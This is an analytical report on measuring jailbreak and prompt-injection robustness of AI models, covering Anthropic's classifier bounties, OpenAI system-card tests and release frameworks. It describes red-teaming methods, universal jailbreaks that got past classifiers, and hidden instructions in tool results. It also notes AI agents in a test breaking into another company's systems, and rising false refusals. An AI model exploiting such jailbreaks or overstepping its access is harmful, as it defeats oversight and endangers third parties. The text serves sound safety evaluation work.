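Attempts are also rarely independent. Testers often write many requests from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction. If 300 requests come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 88 independent requests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial. A second trial would need a different person starting fresh.

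The comparison with side effects fails completely once somebody finds a jailbreak, because other people can copy it. Suppose a thousand would-be attackers work separately, and each has a 0.3% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is about 95%. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everyone else's chance of success is close to 100% until the developer blocks it.

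### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has tested one family of safeguards both on fixed test sets and with human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. They used the examples to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. Their paper covers two versions of the system, and the results are easy to mix up.

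The researchers opened the first version, a prototype, to a bug bounty for two months. An estimated 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and claim "over 3,000". But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

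The second version was practical, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The researchers tested it on a fixed set of machine-made jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The company's own summary, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 10,000 prompts and an attack success rate of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the first version, so that figure and the 0.38 points describe different systems.

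In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For the first five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after the fifth day, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in about 2,600 hours of attempts, assuming participants spread their effort evenly over the week.

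The bounty result looks less surprising if each participant counts as one trial. With no success among 183 people, the rule of three gives each person a chance of success of up to 1.6%. In the public challenge, 1 in 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%. At that rate, there is a 58% chance that all 183 bounty participants would have failed. This calculation is rough because the two tests differed in their questions, rewards and feedback. Still, the bounty result gave little reason to expect that a larger crowd would fail as well.

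*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties on four later systems, again with eight questions. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The universal jailbreaks in the table got all eight answered at that level.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary queries refused |
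|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first screen, costlier second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version also adds only 3.5% as much computation as the system in the first row does. This is clear engineering progress over the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

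The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The production version faced 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, far fewer than the first system did. At the first system's rate, testers would find 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in that many attempts, and would find none about a third of the time. The high-risk vulnerabilities are somewhat stronger evidence, since testers found one and the first system's rate would predict 3.7. A result that low would still happen by chance about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent and ignore changes in the questions, the rewards and the guarded model.

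The zero in the third row means that bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

A failed bounty search is evidence that an attack takes a lot of effort, even when it is poor evidence that no attack exists. The four universal jailbreaks for the first system in the table took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own account, and the one for the second system took 100. This effort matters because Sharma and colleagues mainly want to stop people without expertise from getting expert help. A jailbreak that only specialists with automated tools can find is out of reach for many of those people, at least until somebody publishes it.

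Kaur shows how to weigh it. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a search succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. When a search fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, one failed search divides the odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's attack success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the same testers break nearly everything, with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.85$, a failed search reduces the odds by only a third. These values are illustrative, and to estimate $q_1$ a developer needs to run the same search against a system already known to be weak (a positive control). Kaur finds that developers often have such systems but almost never report the search's results against them. The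 bounties in the table are a partial substitute, because they show that this kind of search can find universal jailbreaks in some systems and miss them in others.

Medical researchers face the same problem with trials that report no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, in how many patients and for how long. A reader assessing a jailbreak search needs to know who the testers were, what access they had, what they stood to gain and why they stopped.

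The value of testing hours depends on who did the testing, so UK AISI's expert hours can't simply be added to a bounty's. Sharma's team counted participants as active if they had sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers had blocked them three times, which is a low bar. But participants in Anthropic's tests had some advantages over real attackers, which makes a failure to find a jailbreak stronger evidence of robustness. The bounty hunters received a description of the system and learned which of their answers had passed. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

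The testers' goal matters as well. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the original bounty asked for a single jailbreak that worked on every question, since one that worked on only some would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the 113 reports got more than six questions answered at half detail. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a novice needs help with nearly every step of a long process. Their illustrative model gives each step a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the score of their most successful tester. If a process had ten independent steps and each needed such an answer, the chance of getting them all would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. That is less reassuring if the attacker can find the missing steps elsewhere.

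Developers also decide which successes to count. One bounty report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it against the classifiers, although an attacker would still have received the answers from a live product with the same error.

The bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had no financial reason to improve on that. Sharma and colleagues concede that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The top reward in the later bounties was $35,000, and criminals may stand to gain much more. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expects adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

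The stopping rule is the easiest of these to overlook. A company that fixes each jailbreak and restarts its count will eventually be able to report many hours without one, whether or not it chose the number in advance. Kaur wants developers to register their test plans and decision criteria beforehand. It would also help to know whether testers were still making new discoveries when they stopped. Software testers can estimate the chance that the next input will trigger a new behavior from the number of behaviors seen exactly once so far, and *STADS* (2018) applies this method to long test campaigns that haven't produced a crash. By the same logic, if jailbreak testers had found many partial jailbreaks only once each, there would probably be more to find, and one of those might be universal.

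## What do developers report in their system cards?

A system card can include both success rates and searches that found nothing. The developer chooses which tests to include, and that choice can change a lot within a year. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra have almost nothing in common with the one in its GPT-5.2 card from nine months earlier.

OpenAI mostly reports how often the model withstands an attack, so a high number is good, and a refusal rate of 91.5% corresponds to an attack success rate of 8.5%. The same cards also include attack success rates, where a low number is good. The table lists six tests from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

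| Card and test | Figure reported | Target | Attack budget | Judge | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, adapted StrongREJECT | Answers within policy (higher is better) | Model, safeguards not specified | Known jailbreaks | OpenAI's policy graders | Some grader errors |
| GPT-5.6 and Astra, attacks over a conversation | Cases that withstand every attempt (higher is better) | Model without full safeguards | Rising number of attempts | Grader that scores harmfulness | More variance at high budgets |
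| GPT-5.6, one universal jailbreak | Cybersecurity tasks solved (lower is better) | Model with and without blocking | One jailbreak, reused | Whether the task is solved | Single percentages |
| GPT-5.6, deployment simulation | Violations per 100,000 turns (lower is better) | Model | No attacker | Automatic labels | Median error of 1.2 times |
| Astra, fixed jailbreak prompts | Prompts refused (higher is better) | Model without production safeguards | Fixed prompts | Not specified | 95% confidence intervals |
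| Astra, prompt injection test with Gray Swan | Attacks that succeed (lower is better) | Version with safeguards | Up to 15 attempts | Not specified | Labeled an estimate |

None of the six counts false refusals, which OpenAI measures separately.

### From StrongREJECT to the worst case

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted the StrongREJECT benchmark by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its own tests of forbidden content. The graders from those tests then decided whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies, whereas Souly and colleagues had built StrongREJECT to score how specific and convincing an answer is. OpenAI also removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe.

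Filtering of this kind lowers every score. If a model fails 15 of 300 prompts and the developer removes 200 prompts that every model passes, the model's score drops from 95% to 85% although its behavior is the same. The shorter test distinguishes better between OpenAI's models. But nobody can compare its scores with StrongREJECT scores from elsewhere, and it would not detect a new model's failures on the removed prompts.

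GPT-5.2 Thinking did better on this test than its predecessor, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse. OpenAI investigated the drop and attributed some of the errors to the graders and the rest to an apparent regression on requests about illicit activity.

By July 2026, the GPT-5.6 card had a different jailbreak test. The attacker now holds a conversation with the model, reacts to its answers and changes strategy, using methods from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. The result is a "worst-case defender success rate". If the attacker has $n$ attempts, the model passes only if all $n$ fail, so this is the best-of-$K$ rate turned upside down:

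$$\text{worst-case defender success}_n = 1-\mathrm{ASR}_n$$

OpenAI plots attack success rate against the number of attempts, so readers can check the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. OpenAI expects the results to vary more at high attempt counts because the grader has to be right on all $n$ attempts. It calls the results "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 Thinking.

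In the same card, OpenAI warns alongside its tests of forbidden content that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from outside the table "should generally not be considered directly comparable to these most recent results". The Astra card repeats the warning. Scores for older models can also differ from those OpenAI published at launch, because it reruns the tests on the latest versions of those models. A regulator looking for a trend should use scores from a single table.

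### Prompts built to beat earlier models

In the Astra card, OpenAI kept the multi-turn attacks and added a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The prompts were written by attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent, GPT-Red. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. GPT-6 Luna is a smaller, cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra.

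| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

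The fall in the attack success rate for high-risk biology, from 94.2% to 2.7% in two months, may overstate the gain in robustness. OpenAI says it expected low scores from the older models because the attackers designed the prompts to beat them. Choosing prompts this way can create a large gap even between equally robust models. For example, two models might each fail on 10% of all jailbreak prompts, with a prompt that beats one no more likely than any other to beat the second. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first model, that model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%.

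Another table in the Astra card shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is much safer than its 10.3% score suggests. It answered safely 94.3% of the time on severe biology requests taken from synthetic data, red-teaming and production. Neither test included the production safeguards, and the scores differ by 84 percentage points because the requests differ.

Some of Astra's improvement is certainly real. OpenAI trained it against automated attackers. To check that it had not just learned patterns in their prompts, OpenAI took half the test prompts in each category from an attacker that had produced no training data. The table combines the two halves, but assuming that Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half gives a minimum refusal rate for the unfamiliar half. That minimum is $2\times 97.3-100=94.6\%$ in high-risk biology and 83% in cybersecurity.

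The multi-turn test compares old and new models more fairly because the attacker adapts to each model. Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those in training.

The confidence intervals are a welcome addition, and they are about as wide as one would expect with 400 prompts per category. They account for chance variation within that set of prompts, but not for the possibility that the set favors the newer model.

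### Prompt injection scores

OpenAI's prompt injection tests have changed even faster. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in simulated email connectors and function call results. Both GPT-5.2 models scored close to the maximum, but the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, and OpenAI warned that the scores didn't show how the models would handle new attacks.

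In July, seven months later, OpenAI published results for stronger attacks on search and function calling, in largely the same format. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had a near-perfect score in December, scored 56.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0%. The drop showed how narrow the December test had been. By September, OpenAI had also retired the July tests because recent models were doing too well on them.

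Astra's system card gives two main results on hidden instructions. In OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over queries, up from 96.23%. The other test came from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, and used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

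Repetition explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the tests, such as harder attacks or different tasks. The 15-attempt figure is more relevant to a deployer whose agent reads untrusted web pages all day, since an attacker can plant instructions on as many pages as they like.

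The Gray Swan chart shows results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The separate rates with and without safeguards in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 are more informative, because a company that plans to build its own agent can use them to see how much protection comes from the model.

### Forecasting violations in ordinary use

OpenAI uses a deployment simulation to estimate how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users, which attack tests can't measure. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models, leaving out conversations with images or other media. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a new version of the last answer in each conversation, and an automatic labeler marked the answers that broke policy. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6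 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

A violation rate of 0.0086% amounts to 8,600 violations in every 100 million turns, but a test with a few hundred prompts would almost certainly miss it.

OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and comparing the result with the model's actual behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. If the harassment forecast is off by that factor, the real rate is about 7.2 or 10.3 per 100,000. A more demanding check would compare an old forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its procedure had since changed too much, in its view, for a fair comparison to be feasible.

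The simulation predicted about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5, but two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and forbidden responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, that rule would produce about one false alarm.

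These forecasts are of little use for predicting jailbreaks. The users in the old conversations were reacting to GPT-5.5, whereas an attacker would react to the new model and try again. People planning a crime also have a reason not to share their data. And the forecasts count what the model writes before any classifier acts, so they don't predict what users will see.

The Astra card has no forecast of this kind for harmful content, so readers can't tell whether the 8.6 figure rose or fell with the next model. For that card, OpenAI used deployment simulation to predict misbehavior by coding agents inside the company, and found 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

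### False refusals

OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary for Astra, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model improved on both measures.

That claim covers OpenAI's general tests, and biology is an exception. Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biology requests without refusing, down from 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, and it means false refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. In return, the share of severe requests that received safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.8%.

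An outside test found a larger increase in false refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%. That may well be a good trade in a weapons-related field, but a university biology department would want to know about it before switching models.

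A model can also score better on jailbreak tests because it refuses too many legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### With and without safeguards

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as progress in the "model layer" of its safeguards, but explained in the system card, not the announcement, that the production safeguards were off during the test. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that 8.5% of such jailbreaks work on the product.

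The product's rate could be lower, because classifiers would block some of the model's answers. It could also be higher, because real attackers can write new prompts after the old ones fail. The Gray Swan result for Astra is also 8.5%, but the match is a coincidence, since that figure is for prompt injection with safeguards on and 15 attempts.

The research organization FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should publish test results with and without safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 system cards do this in places. The clearest example is OpenAI's test of a universal jailbreak that it found with automated tools while preparing GPT-5.6. OpenAI measured the jailbreak's success by how many tasks the model solved on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

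| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, first campaign | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its skill after the jailbreak. This matters because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model unable to give useful answers. The third row shows that blocking stopped most of the attack. Reporting only the system-level figure of 10% would have hidden how completely the defence depended on blocking from outside the model.

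The 0% applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. In the same card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing.

For most attacks the cards don't give such pairs, and combining figures for separate layers can't reliably replace them. In the fixed-prompt test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the cybersecurity prompts. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the monitoring system missed 19.4% of dangerous cybersecurity content in a set of hard cases. Multiplying 41% by 19.4% gives about 8%, but that assumes both tests used the same kind of prompt and that the two layers' mistakes are unrelated. A disguise that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. Even on identical prompts, the share that gets past both layers could be anywhere from 0% to 19.4%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.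 OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers to keep this overlap small.

The monitoring figure also leaves out false alarms.

OpenAI mostly describes its searches for jailbreaks against Astra's full safeguards in words rather than numbers. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require that an attack unlock forbidden help and then consider how much of the model's skill survives. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added fixes. It reports that one part of its automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, compared with over 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The lower figure leaves out the computation used by the attacker models, which had also become more efficient, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI tried less hard.

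OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers jailbreak robustness under safeguards, according to the outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). The model-level percentages are in a different chapter.

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are also a good reason to test each layer of safeguards separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio, describes tests of a version with no biological safeguards, one with the system-level classifiers off, and others with full production safeguards. One task asked for help evading the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material. The versions with production safeguards refused every time, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated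 version that refused every request in the task. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen every request refused and missed that the model rarely refused without the classifiers.

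## How do company safety frameworks use jailbreak tests to decide on release?

When SecureBio found that an early version of one OpenAI model rarely refused a dangerous request, OpenAI supplied an improved version. Whether a bad result can also stop a release depends on the developer's frontier safety framework. The large developers' frameworks are largely similar. The developer names a capability that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and tests whether a new model has it. If the model has it, or the developer can't rule that out, the framework requires safeguards, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough.

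Jailbreak tests inform that last judgment. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide dangerous capabilities.

### What counts as enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High capability level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs such safeguards even during development.

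Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

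Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it. The suggested measures of jailbreak robustness include how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, and how the model does in bounties and on benchmarks. But the framework sets no thresholds for these measures, and the safeguards chapters of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards don't give any for jailbreaks either, so an outsider can't tell how close either model came to failing.

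Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, includes a standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this argument to require a strong case that jailbreaks can't get round the safeguards reliably and for long.

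However, that is Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry, which it expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. Anthropic itself commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) measures, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

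The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case that a corporate governance body must find adequate. Meta's February 2025 framework rules out release until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate" and a leadership team has confirmed the reduction. Neither company expressed its standard as a maximum attack success rate.

xAI did set a number. Its August 2025 framework allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. xAI issued a revised framework in December 2025, and a further version from xAI took effect on June 30, 2026, so nobody should assume that the 2025 ceiling still applies.

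| Developer and version | Safeguards are enough if | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | They are at least as strong as ASL-3; a strong argument is the aim | Qualitative, with an earlier system as the minimum |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Qualitative, with a final decision by the CEO |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case is adequate | Qualitative, judged by a governance body |
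| Meta, February 2025 | The remaining risk is moderate | Qualitative, judged by a leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Number |

xAI's ceiling of 1 in 20 depends on what the company counts as a restricted request. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that on the company's own set of harmful chat requests, the violation rate was 0.00 for plain requests and no higher than 0.02 with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, it was 0.30. Grok 4.20 would therefore pass on the first test and fail on the second. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt at a request had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 times would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.95^{14}$, or about 51%.

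### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

ASL-3 had a security standard to protect against theft of the model and a deployment standard to protect against misuse of the product. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This made the deployment standard more important, which required any generally available system to pass intensive red-teaming.

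The red-teaming had no numerical pass mark. It had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic already had its Constitutional Classifiers results, including the 4.4% attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts and the universal jailbreak from the public challenge in February. That jailbreak evidently didn't disqualify the approach. Anthropic based its decision to activate ASL-3 on the capability tests, but it decided ASL-3 was enough by judging how difficult a jailbreak would be and how long it would last.

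A bad result could in principle have stopped the release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. However, Anthropic itself decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic weakened the commitment in its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It now promises to delay a model only in a few defined situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

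### GPT-5.6

OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and biology, so it needed sufficient safeguards before releasing them in July 2026. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours. Further fixes cut the best jailbreak's success rate on CyberGym tasks from 10.0% to 0%.

Four private red-teaming firms started work on June 3, five weeks before launch. OpenAI let them see its monitoring model's reasoning and which requests the classifiers flagged, information a real attacker couldn't see. OpenAI reports that before launch it fixed everything they found, but it gives no success rates for their attacks before or after the fixes.

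UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests and expected to find more, so the 0% result can't have settled the matter. OpenAI considers it likely that any model has some jailbreaks, and its stated aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. But UK AISI, which also had privileged access, often needed only hours.

OpenAI's case therefore had to rest on more than jailbreak resistance. One argument is that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take far more effort and the model's work would get worse. This argument is good for jailbreaks that work on a single task but much weaker for universal ones. Some of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing exploits.

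The other argument is about capability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't attack well-protected targets from start to finish on its own. OpenAI also judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that a broad release would therefore help defenders more than attackers. These findings probably mattered more to the decision than any attack success rate. UK AISI's results would have been much harder to accept for a model that could carry out such attacks alone.

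OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't specify any test result that would have stopped the release. On severe biology requests, the share of answers that OpenAI graded as not unsafe fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called a slight regression. OpenAI also forecast that the new model would produce more forbidden sexual content. It said the model still met its "safety bar" in that area but didn't define that bar. OpenAI did keep adding safeguards in response to the jailbreak tests.

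### GPT-6 Astra

With Astra, the capability finding came first and caused delays. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

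OpenAI stopped work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training. The pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

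On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August it still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. The rule could be read strictly as requiring a complete halt until the new standard existed, though OpenAI could argue that its August security requirements and the safeguards it described in September were that standard. In its September post, OpenAI explains that the safeguards have to prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected systems and prevent Astra from taking harmful actions on its own, but it doesn't include a way to measure whether they succeed.

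OpenAI publicized a refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result can't have been enough to justify release, because it came from tests without the production safeguards. It is evidence that one layer of protection had improved.

Tests of the full system bear more directly on the decision. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% when it had the access meant for vetted security professionals. With the public safeguards on, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on that benchmark. This is quite strong evidence that the safeguards stop old jailbreaks, since the model had the ability they were blocking. It is weaker evidence that they stop new ones, and OpenAI was still testing its protections against jailbreaks from its latest searches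 when it published the card.

Limiting access also made the decision easier. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 2.4% of requests to build a working exploit demonstration under its normal settings, and 92% when the user is in a vetted program called Daybreak Blue. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the model in that comparison, so it doesn't measure robustness. With these limits, though, OpenAI could release Astra to the public without giving everyone its most dangerous skills. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI uses a setting that refuses more requests.

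OpenAI's published account doesn't include a jailbreak result that would have blocked the launch. When OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, a new round of red-teaming was still in progress. A severe finding in the next two days might have delayed the release, but OpenAI had not said publicly what would count as severe. The delays it announced came from the Critical finding and the Hugging Face incident, not from a failed jailbreak test.

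### Should the pass mark be a number?

One argument for numerical limits is that the people who decide whether safeguards are sufficient also run the company that wants to sell the model, and they can loosen their reading of a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" after seeing the results. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any level of capability. The Astra release supports this objection, since OpenAI approved a Critical model with the same words it had used for High ones. If OpenAI had published a maximum success rate for a specified attack beforehand, anyone could have checked the system card against it.

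The number has to be public for this to work. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its capability tests in advance. On a test of debugging AI research code, for example, Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI reports was below the threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. The card doesn't give the threshold alongside the score, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed it by one point or fifteen.

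Anthropic has argued from experience against fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped relying on preset evaluations to decide whether a model was near a dangerous capability. It wrote that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". Its argument against fixed capability tests applies at least as strongly to jailbreak tests, because attackers look for whatever the last test missed.

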